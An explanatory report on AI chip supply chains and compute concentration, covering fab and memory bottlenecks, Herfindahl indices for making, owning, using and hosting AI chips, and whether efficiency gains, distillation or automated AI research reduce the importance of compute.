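# How control of chip factories and AI computing clusters shapes power, safety and opportunity

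## What chip factories and computing clusters are, and why they might matter

AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, are processors that do simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Creating and using an AI model both require enormous amounts of this arithmetic. Only a few factories can make the best AI chips. Most of the AI chips they make go to data centers, where technicians wire thousands of them into a cluster that can work on one task. People in the field call this capacity "compute" and measure it by the number of chips or the number of operations performed.

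Governments and companies compete for this hardware because AI cannot run without it and may come to matter a great deal for wealth, security and science. Whoever controls the hardware may end up controlling much else, but that conclusion rests on several further assumptions, some of which depend on how chips are made.

### From a design to a cluster

The supply chain begins with a design, a set of files that specify where billions of transistors go. Nvidia is the best-known designer. Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei also design AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks computing hardware. Designers depend on specialized software, and MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys, among the dominant companies at this stage. Designing chips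 doesn't require a factory, but a newcomer would struggle to copy the engineers' experience and, in Nvidia's case, the large body of software that customers have already written for its chips.

A factory then prints the design, layer by layer, onto a wafer, which is a thin disc of silicon. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells EUV machines, and a single one can weigh 165 tons. ASML also depends on its own suppliers. *The Machine Behind AI*, an unsigned web report and so a weak source, names two German firms, Carl Zeiss SMT and Trumpf, as makers of components that nobody else can supply. Because ASML has no competitor, there is no typical construction time to quote for this step. A challenger would have to reproduce the optics, the light source and the suppliers'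 know-how before it started on a building.

Most of the waiting happens at the factory, or fab. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips to other companies' designs and produces nearly all the leading AI chips. Mint's *‘No more wafers’* notes that only Samsung and Intel also manufacture at the leading edge. Experience with older chips is of limited help at the leading edge. The Hoover Institution (2023) pointed to two large, established contract manufacturers, UMC and GlobalFoundries, that chose not to invest in competing there.

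According to Will Hunt, an analyst at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the owner of a new fab first secures land and permits, then spends a year or more on the shell of the building, perhaps another year installing equipment and proving that it works, and some months more after that. A large fab may hold 2,000 process tools, according to Semiconductor Digest. It also reported figures from the construction company Exyte showing that a fab in the United States takes about 38 months from permits and design to the first wafers, while a very large plant in Taiwan takes about 20. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the gap to slow American permits and to crews that do not build around the clock.

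A fab that has produced its first wafers still needs time to reach volume production. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts that building a fab takes two to three years and bringing it up to full output takes another one to two, in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He was answering a question about a competitor, so he had a commercial interest in making the job sound hard. But his estimate is consistent with Exyte's figures and with TSMC's own record in Arizona. The company has finished building its second fab there but doesn't plan to start high-volume production until the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

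All of this assumes that the manufacturer already knows how to make the chip. If it must also develop a new generation of the manufacturing process, the total is five to seven years, Wei estimates in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC leads the industry, so an outsider should expect to need longer.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in tall stacks beside the processor, because a fast processor is of little use if data reach it slowly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. By the end of 2025, HBM accounted for about two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). A memory plant is also a clean room full of delicate tools, including EUV machines, so it probably takes about as long to build as a fab. Large customers have reportedly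 offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, but Epoch AI still expected the shortage to last through 2027.

Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one working chip. TSMC's method places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon, with denser and shorter wiring than ordinary packaging allows. Packaging capacity seems to grow faster than fabrication capacity. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but TSMC's expansion eased it during 2025. People forget this step when they count factories. TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia, so a processor made at its Arizona fab still has to travel to Taiwan before anyone can use it.

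Production of finished chips grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps, and the slowest step changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 and 2025 the four leading American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge processor wafers. A designer that ran short of wafers could get more by outbidding a phone maker. It could secure little more memory or packaging this way, because AI chips already used almost all the supply. By late 2026 wafers had become scarce too, and Wei told his customers, half-jokingly, that he had none left to share.

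The last step is building the cluster, where the main constraints are money, land and electricity rather than know-how. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas will cost $32 billion, need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, and have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4. Epoch AI (2025) put the typical investment at $29 billion per gigawatt, which is roughly the output of a large nuclear plant. Sites on this scale can still be built quickly. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the time from the start of construction to operation at between just over a year and about 3.6 years, and Quartz (2026) reported that xAI was aiming to reach a gigawatt at its Colossus 2 site in 12 months.

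Given these timings, a lead in clusters is easier to overtake than a lead in fabrication or lithography. A rival with enough money, electricity and chips could match a new data center in a year or two, but the supply of chips depends on fabrication and lithography, where catching up takes longer.

### Training, inference and how to count them

Chips in a cluster do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates or improves a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, called weights. Inference uses the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but a popular model gives a vast number of answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) concluded that most AI compute goes to inference, but it relied on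 companies' own estimates, such as 90% at Amazon's cloud business, which are several years old. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, offers more recent support. It estimated that a single frontier training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while it lasts. Training the best model therefore depends on having one very large cluster, while serving it to the world or using it on a great many problems at once depends on having many clusters.

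The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ of them per second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. Suppose a developer wants to spend 10²⁶ FLOP on a model, and suppose the chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed, since they lose time waiting for data and for one another. Each chip then delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, and the run takes

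10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 7,900 years on one H100. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish in 29 days.

Because newer chips are faster, analysts convert each type into H100-equivalents (H100e) instead of just counting chips. A chip with 2.5 times the computing power of an H100 counts as 2.5 H100e, so 40,000 of them could do the same 29-day job as 100,000 H100s. The conversion makes stocks of different chips comparable, but it is rough because it ignores differences in memory and networking, which affect how much of a chip's theoretical speed a developer gets. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that customers had received roughly 15 million H100e by late 2025, and that 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of them.

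### What hardware has that data and software lack

Besides chips, a developer needs data, algorithms (the methods by which a model learns) and skilled people. What comes out is a set of weights. Data, algorithms and weights are all information, and information is hard to keep. Someone who steals a copy of a model's weights leaves the owner with a complete set, and can pass on further copies at almost no cost. Someone who steals a rack of chips leaves the owner with an empty rack. Sastry and colleagues put the difference in the economist's terms: computing hardware is excludable, because whoever has the chips can keep others off them, and rivalrous, because one party's use of a chip takes that capacity away from everyone else. They recall that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, and failed. (They go on to argue that the same properties make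 chips a good handle for regulation.)

The contrast isn't absolute. Smugglers move chips across borders, and foreign customers can rent chips and use them remotely. Someone who copies a model still needs the hardware to run it. Sastry and colleagues point out that frontier models are too large to run efficiently at scale on household machines, and that serving one to many users takes thousands of AI chips. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, spread the ability to use AI widely, but how much each user gets out of them still depends on hardware.

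### Refusing, running and selling

Whoever holds computing hardware can deny it to others, run AI on it, or sell access to it. These are different powers, though people often treat them as one when they talk about "control of compute."

A supplier, or a government with authority over suppliers, can refuse a sale. Epoch AI reports that Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024. New American export controls then effectively closed that market. The US government owned neither the memory nor the factory, and Samsung is a South Korean company, so control can belong to someone other than the owner.

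Owners of the hardware can use it to run AI that produces answers, software or research. Google uses most of its TPUs this way, in its own data centers. Owners can also sell access to the hardware. Most AI developers rent their compute, and outside China they rent it chiefly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Sastry and colleagues. A cloud company has to choose between selling an hour of chip time and using it to run its own models, and it loses revenue when it refuses a customer.

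TSMC and ASML could withhold a great deal, but they do not operate the giant clusters and cannot take back what they have already sold. They control the flow of new equipment, while cluster owners control the equipment already in use, which stays useful for some years. Epoch AI found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. If suppliers cut off a buyer today, that buyer would fall behind gradually.

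### If AI did most of the thinking

The largest claims about hardware concern an AI-saturated world, which does not yet exist. In that world, AI would do most of the thinking work that people are now paid for, and the stock of chips would limit how much gets done. In 2026, a company that wants more legal research or engineering still mostly needs more lawyers or engineers, even if AI makes each of them faster. In an AI-saturated world, it would instead run more copies of a model. The number of copies would depend on its chips, so doubling the chips would roughly double the work it could do.

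That requires AI to do the work with little human help, and chips to be scarcer than the other things the work needs. Epoch AI describes two competing pictures, AI as a powerful tool and AI as a virtual worker, and only the virtual worker leads to saturation. If AI remains a tool, people's time and judgment still limit output, and extra chips add less to it. Output would have other limits even with many virtual workers. Epoch AI expected the physical side of research to advance less by 2030 than anything digital, because laboratories and clinical trials run at their own pace. Even a sound argument that assumes saturation may have little bearing on 2026.

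### Power, safety and opportunity

Power here means the ability to change what others can do, with or without their consent. For example, American export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, and Huawei now relies on a separate manufacturing chain for its Ascend AI chips.

Safety means protection from serious harm caused by AI, whether because someone misuses it or because it acts against the intentions of the people in charge of it. Hardware matters to safety because it offers a way to see and limit what developers do. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to notify the government of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, the quantity in the calculation above, and to share the results of tests in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

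Opportunity here means what people who own neither fabs nor clusters can still do and earn with AI. University researchers are the clearest case so far. Their compute has grown far more slowly than industry's, and Sastry and colleagues give this as one reason many computer science professors have taken full-time or part-time jobs at companies. Those who stay cannot run some experiments, and fewer independent researchers are left to check companies' claims about their own models.

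## Who makes, owns, uses and hosts AI chips

In 2025 Oracle filled a data center in Abilene, Texas, with Nvidia chips made by TSMC, and OpenAI ran its models on them. TSMC, Oracle, OpenAI and the US government each had some control over this hardware. TSMC could have declined to make the chips, Oracle could have rented them to someone else, OpenAI decided what to use them for, and the site was subject to American law.

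Control of AI chips takes at least four forms: making them, owning them, using them and hosting them (having them on one's territory). Some forms are much more concentrated than others. A single company sells all the machines that print the finest layers of a chip, while ownership of the finished chips, measured company by company, would not count as highly concentrated under American antitrust guidelines.

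### Making

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl index. Take each company's share of a market in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopolist scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. Squaring gives large shares much more weight, so a company with 90% of a market adds 8,100 on its own, and how its rivals divide the other 10% hardly changes the total. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. Since 2023, American antitrust agencies have treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, a threshold equivalent to five or six equal companies.

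Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the steps of the AI supply chain, mostly using shares from market research firms. The paper has no company-level index for fabrication, but TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives enough shares to compute one. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC took 72.5% of the world's revenue from contract chipmaking, Samsung 5.9%, China's SMIC 5.4%, UMC 3.9% and GlobalFoundries 3.2%. The squares of these shares are 5,256, 35, 29, 15 and 10, and the smaller companies add fewer than ten points between them, so the index is about 5,350, nearly all of it from TSMC.

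| Step | Leading share | Index | Source of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | 74%, three companies | 2,030 | Akimitsu |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57%, largest company | 4,174 | Akimitsu |
| Contract chipmaking, old and new processes | 72.5%, TSMC | about 5,350 | TrendForce |
| Advanced packaging | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 | Akimitsu |
| EUV lithography machines | 100%, ASML | 10,000 | Akimitsu |
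| AI processors | 86%, one company | none available | Akimitsu |
| Leading-edge fabrication | 92%, Taiwan | none available | Akimitsu |

TSMC's share of contract chipmaking covers old processes as well as new ones, including chips for televisions and laptops, so it understates the company's position at the leading edge. The share is also rising. Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) puts it at 70.4% in the last quarter of 2025, which gives an index of about 5,075. The 92% for leading-edge fabrication is Taiwan's share rather than TSMC's, and it comes from 2021 research, before TSMC opened its Arizona plant. The 90% for packaging refers to the method TSMC developed. A wider definition of advanced packaging would give a lower number, though perhaps not a more useful one, since most current AI chips rely on that method.

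The 86% figure for AI processors (the company is plainly Nvidia) looks too high as a share of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. The world total was about 20 million, so Nvidia's designs supplied around 65% of it. Part of the gap probably comes from Google and Amazon, which do a great deal of AI work on chips they design mainly for their own data centers rather than for outside buyers. The higher figure better describes the market facing a company that wants to buy chips, while the lower one better describes how much of the world's AI runs on Nvidia's designs.

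A high index also isn't the same as power. Akimitsu cites economists' warning that a company can have a large share because it is good at its job, so what matters is why concentration rose. The paper's answer is that these steps are special because each has few or no substitutes. That seems right for the short run, but the index doesn't measure how long a substitute would take to appear. China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply of gallium, a metal that some chips require, which gives an index of 9,804, almost as high as ASML's. But gallium is a byproduct of aluminum ores, and a few producers outside China were still recovering it in 2020. Restarting that production would take money and some years, whereas no company other than ASML has ever sold an EUV machine.

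The index also doesn't show how a supplier could use its position. If an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ%. Gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost that even a tenfold rise in its price would barely change the total, so a gallium producer's leverage comes from refusing to sell. High-bandwidth memory makes up two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs, so a 10% rise in its price adds almost 7% to those costs. Its three makers therefore have leverage through price as well as supply.

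### Owning

Ownership of AI chips is less concentrated than their manufacture, but a few companies still hold most of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 to five American hyperscalers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. A later Epoch AI analysis puts their share at 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American hyperscalers.

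The next-largest owners are much smaller than the hyperscalers. CoreWeave, the biggest of the newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, had about 850,000 H100e. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the rest, which includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, national laboratories and businesses that bought chips for their own use.

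No public register of AI chips exists, so all of these figures are inferred. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold by dividing the sellers' revenue by average prices, then estimates who bought them. Nvidia says its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI took financial analysts' estimates of how that half divides and adjusted them to fit what each company spent on equipment. By these estimates, Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, Meta for 13%, and Google and Amazon for about 9% each.

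Large customers also get discounts, so they get more chips per dollar. If customers with half the market pay 10% less than everyone else, they get (1 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.10), or about 1.06, times as many chips per dollar as the average buyer. The researchers assign Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers. For xAI, they use estimates of what its data centers contain.

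This method gives firmer results for some companies than for others. Google's lead does not depend much on how analysts divide Nvidia's sales, because almost 4 million of its 5 million H100e are TPUs (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Microsoft's figure depends almost entirely on that division. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a double count of Oracle's Nvidia chips that had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%.

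The estimates also omit Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips, which are few, and chips that Nvidia had made but not yet sold. The 5% for China excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and smuggled chips, which could amount to between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e. The estimates also define ownership loosely. When investors and a technology company jointly own a data center, its chips count as the technology company's, because the aim is to describe control rather than to value assets.

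Epoch AI notes that the H100e measures capacity for training better than capacity for inference, because it ignores differences in memory. In November 2026 it estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. An owner whose chips are mostly new may therefore have a larger share of the world's inference capacity than of its total H100e.

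The published shares put bounds on the index of ownership concentration. If Google has 25% and the other four hyperscalers split their combined 46% equally, the five contribute about 1,150. The most uneven split that still leaves Google the largest owner would give a second company 25% and a third 21%, raising the contribution to about 1,700. Smaller owners add little, so the index is probably below the 1,800 line either way. Akimitsu reports a similar figure of 1,410 for cloud services, using revenue as a stand-in for chips.

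Ownership is much more concentrated by nationality than by company. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI are all American, and together they owned about 78% of the total. That share alone gives an index above 6,000. A startup that wants to rent chips can seek competing offers from several owners, but a foreign government that wants to avoid depending on any American company has few alternatives.

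All these figures describe the end of 2025 and are going out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, which implies sales of about 13 million H100e that year. According to Epoch AI, quarterly sales of computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued through 2026, the year's sales would exceed 30 million H100e, well over the total for all previous years. In the newest evidence on who is getting these chips, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, twice as many as in the quarter before. That suggests Google's share has held up or grown, but some of those TPUs may belong to Anthropic, which planned to buy a large number in 2026.

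### Using

OpenAI and Anthropic use more computing power than almost any other AI developer but own almost none of it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use chips that their parent companies mostly own, but must share them with the rest of the business. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of the five largest frontier developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025.

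| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure is the best documented. The company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2025, and the estimate converts that power into chips using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives a similar figure of 1.64 million H100e.

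Anthropic's figure is less certain. It rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in making its rival look small. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests it had even less. Both numbers could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. For DeepMind and Meta, the main difficulty is separating frontier AI from everything else Google and Meta do with the same hardware. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta runs large models to choose what people see on Instagram. These intervals are too wide for anyone outside the companies to say whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute.

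The five medians sum to about 6.1 million H100e, roughly 30% of a world stock of about 20 million. But the 20 million figure is for chips sold, and chips take weeks or months to get from the seller into a working cluster. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 and the five used 38% of them. If it is two quarters, about 12 million were running and the five used half. Much of the rest probably went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

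Among the five alone, the shares are 28%, 26%, 19%, 16% and 10%, which gives an index of about 2,200. This is above the line for a highly concentrated market, but the minimum for five companies is 2,000, so the division among them is close to even. Measured by their shares of the whole world stock, the same five companies contribute only about 210 points. Which calculation is relevant depends on which companies could replace one another. Only a few can train a model at the frontier, so the 2,200 is more informative there, but a hospital that wants a model to summarize its records could use compute from almost anyone.

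Shares of use can also change much faster than shares of ownership. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. Applied to the December 2025 figures, that contract would halve SpaceXAI's compute and put Anthropic almost level with DeepMind. The index among the five would rise to nearly 2,400, even though no one had bought or built a chip.

OpenAI and Anthropic may come to use a much larger share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, faster than the world's. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies' combined share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and reaching about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as chip factories and data centers did. The illustration is a calculation more than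 a forecast, since it assumes that the two can keep raising enough money to grow this fast and that owners such as Google will keep renting chips to their competitors.

### Hosting

Company figures do not show where the chips are, because American hyperscalers often build data centers abroad and Epoch AI did not track locations when it estimated ownership. The best evidence on location comes from customs records. In October 2026 Epoch AI used these records and data on domestic production to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18% is in other countries. With these shares, the index by host country is at least 5,280.

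Before that, researchers had to add up the clusters they knew about, which works badly for countries that disclose little. Federal Reserve staff (2026) charted clusters by country from such a list and warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds. Customs records should include chips in unannounced clusters, but they may still miss chips that smugglers have declared as something else.

China's share as a host is 10%, about twice its companies' 5% share as owners. Some of the gap may be smuggled chips, which the ownership figure leaves out, and some may come from differences between two rough methods. A national total also doesn't show how the chips are grouped. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Clusters the size of Huawei's are better suited to serving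 users than to training the largest models.

A foreign-owned data center is subject to the law of the country where it stands. If an American company builds one in Ireland, Irish and European authorities decide whether it gets a permit and a grid connection, how it must treat personal data, and whether inspectors may enter. In an emergency, the Irish state could cut the power or seize the machines. The company also remains subject to American law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order a company within their jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even data stored abroad. American export rules continue to apply to American-made goods abroad, and they also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. If the two governments' demands conflict, the company has to decide which law to break or whether to leave the country.

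Some governments have responded by backing data centers that local companies own. Nvidia calls this business "sovereign AI". According to Epoch AI, it brought in about 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. American courts have less power over a data center's operator when the owner is local. But the chips still come from Nvidia and American export rules still apply to them, so the host country will need an American license or exemption to buy the next generation.

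## Whether chips remain the scarce input

Control of chips matters only if having more chips leads to better AI, or more of it, and nothing cheaper can replace them. American export licensing has much less effect if a country without the newest chips can get the same results from better software or by copying someone else's model. AI systems that improve their own software might also reduce the need for new chips. Chips could remain useful but stop being the scarce input if electricity ran short first.

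### What more compute buys

Models trained with more compute have tended to be better for as long as anyone has kept records. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, rise by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. A tenfold increase in compute therefore goes with a gain of about 15 points. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

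The slope may overstate the effect of chips alone, since the companies with the most chips can also afford the best researchers and data. Because the relationship is logarithmic, a developer with 20% more training compute than its rival would expect to score only about one point higher. The same extra compute would let it run 20% more copies of a finished model, so modest differences in hardware mainly affect how much AI a company can run rather than how good it is.

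Epoch AI made the case for scaling in a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, which uses a great deal of compute. Training compute for the largest models had grown 4–5× a year since 2010, and once models began to improve at a task, further scaling tended to improve them predictably. Epoch AI argued that the most important new methods were those that let developers use more compute. It also acknowledged that scaling trends can't predict progress on tasks where models have not yet started to improve.

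### The same result from less compute

Developers keep finding better methods and better data, so the compute needed for a given level of performance falls over time. If it falls by a factor of r each year, the number of years until it has fallen tenfold is

t = 1 ÷ log₁₀ r.

Researchers disagree widely about r. A 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues found a rate of about 3× a year between 2012 and 2023 for pretraining, the phase in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, treats that paper as canonical but covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later phases of training. For each level of capability, the post identifies the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, and measures how fast the compute requirement fell. The median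 rate was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of 10× for all training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates 1.6× with data and model size held fixed.

| Fall in required compute per year | Basis | Time until a 10²⁶ FLOP capability costs 10²⁵ |
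|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 4.9 years |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 2.1 years |
| 6× | intermediate rate, for illustration | 1.3 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI, all training | 1 year |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 10 months |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months |

A run that used 100,000 H100s for 29 days would then need only 10,000 for the same time, which many more companies can afford.

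These estimates partly measure different things. Gundlach's leaves out better data, which may account for most of the progress. MIRI's describes catching up to a level others have already reached, and latecomers can learn from the leaders' published methods and even from their models' answers. The leaders themselves could be improving much more slowly. The method is also noisy. Epoch AI warns that fitting lines to a handful of models has sometimes produced absurd results, such as 30,000× a year. The estimates seem to support "several times a year" but not any single number.

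Some of the measured gain also depends on having a lot of compute. Earlier literature implied that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, tested the main innovations of those years in small training runs and could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even after adding others from the literature. Much of the rest appeared only as runs got larger. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending that trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but the extension covers five orders of magnitude that nobody tested. If it is even roughly right, a developer with few chips gets much less out of the same innovations than one with many.

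Efficiency also helps whoever already has the most chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects, adapting an argument about data from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. Under the performance effect, any given budget, including the largest, buys more performance. Suppose one developer can use 10²⁶ FLOP and another 10²⁵, and efficiency triples. The smaller developer can now do what used to take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the larger one can do what used to take 3 × 10²⁶. The ratio between them is still ten, so the gap on the slope above is still about 15 points.

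Pilz and colleagues note an exception to their argument. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets hardly improved them after that. A leader in a task with a ceiling like this will lose its advantage. In trading or litigation, where AI systems may work directly against each other, being slightly better could continue to matter.

Efficiency gains do little to narrow the gap between the leader and its closest rival, but they steadily weaken any attempt to limit a particular capability to a few actors. They also weaken laws that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute, because models with the same capability can eventually be trained below the threshold.

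### Copying a model

Someone who can download a good model doesn't have to train one. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier in 2026. Efficiency gains explain part of why the lag is so short. If efficiency improves 10× a year, an open-weight developer could match a four-month-old model with slightly less than half the compute used to train it. Efficiency gains alone wouldn't be enough for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute budget.

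Followers can get help from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT and took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. A follower can do something similar with the answers that a commercial model gives to paying customers. The model's owner can cut off accounts it suspects of copying, but it can't sell access to the model without letting customers see the answers.

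The 3% doesn't include the cost of training BERT, the teacher model. Followers who rely on distillation need the leaders to keep training new models to copy. A four-month lag therefore shows how fast capabilities spread from the frontier, but it is much weaker evidence of what the followers could do alone. For a user who can wait four months, though, it makes little difference that only a few companies can afford the original training run.

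### Reaching a capability once and using it widely

Efficient training and copying both reduce the compute needed to reach a capability once, but a copied model still needs chips to run on.

Epoch AI expected a model's lifetime inference to take about as much compute as its training. A company that downloads a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP avoids the training and the experiments behind it, but would still need roughly 10²⁶ FLOP to serve the model as widely as a typical developer would. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10%. If that ratio held for this model, its developer would use about 11 × 10²⁶ FLOP for experiments, training and inference, while the company that downloaded it would use about 1 × 10²⁶.

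Two companies that download the same model get the same capabilities, but one with a million chips can serve a hundred times as many customers as one with 10,000, or try a hundred times as many approaches to a research problem. Whether that matters depends on the purpose. A criminal who wants help with a single attack may need to run only a few copies of a model, so a shortage of chips offers little protection once the weights are public. But a company that wants to do the work of a large law firm, or a government that wants to search its whole country's software for flaws, needs a large number of chips.

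The compute needed to run a model at a given level of ability is also falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate, based on the prices of open-weight models, that the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions falls about 3.2× a year (90% interval 1.5× to 6.8×). This would make chips less scarce if demand for AI work stayed fixed, but so far demand has grown greatly each year, and TSMC was still short of wafers in 2026. Some of TSMC's orders reflect investors' hopes more than present use, so the shortage to date doesn't guarantee one in 2030.

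### AI research without new chips

AI already does part of the work of improving AI. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that developers of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged code that would have taken very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. If AI took over most AI research, better software would let the same chips run more automated researchers, which would improve the software again. Economists are studying whether this loop could keep accelerating progress with a fixed number of chips and human staff. If it could, a company with a large cluster might pull far ahead without more chips from TSMC.

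The main objection is that AI research needs experiments that run on chips. Even a million automated researchers would have to wait for available chips to test their good ideas.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well extra thinking can replace extra compute, using the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies raise their ratio of compute to staff by σ%. With a fixed supply of compute, more researchers can make up for the shortage if σ is above 1, but research effort hits a ceiling however many there are if σ is below 1.

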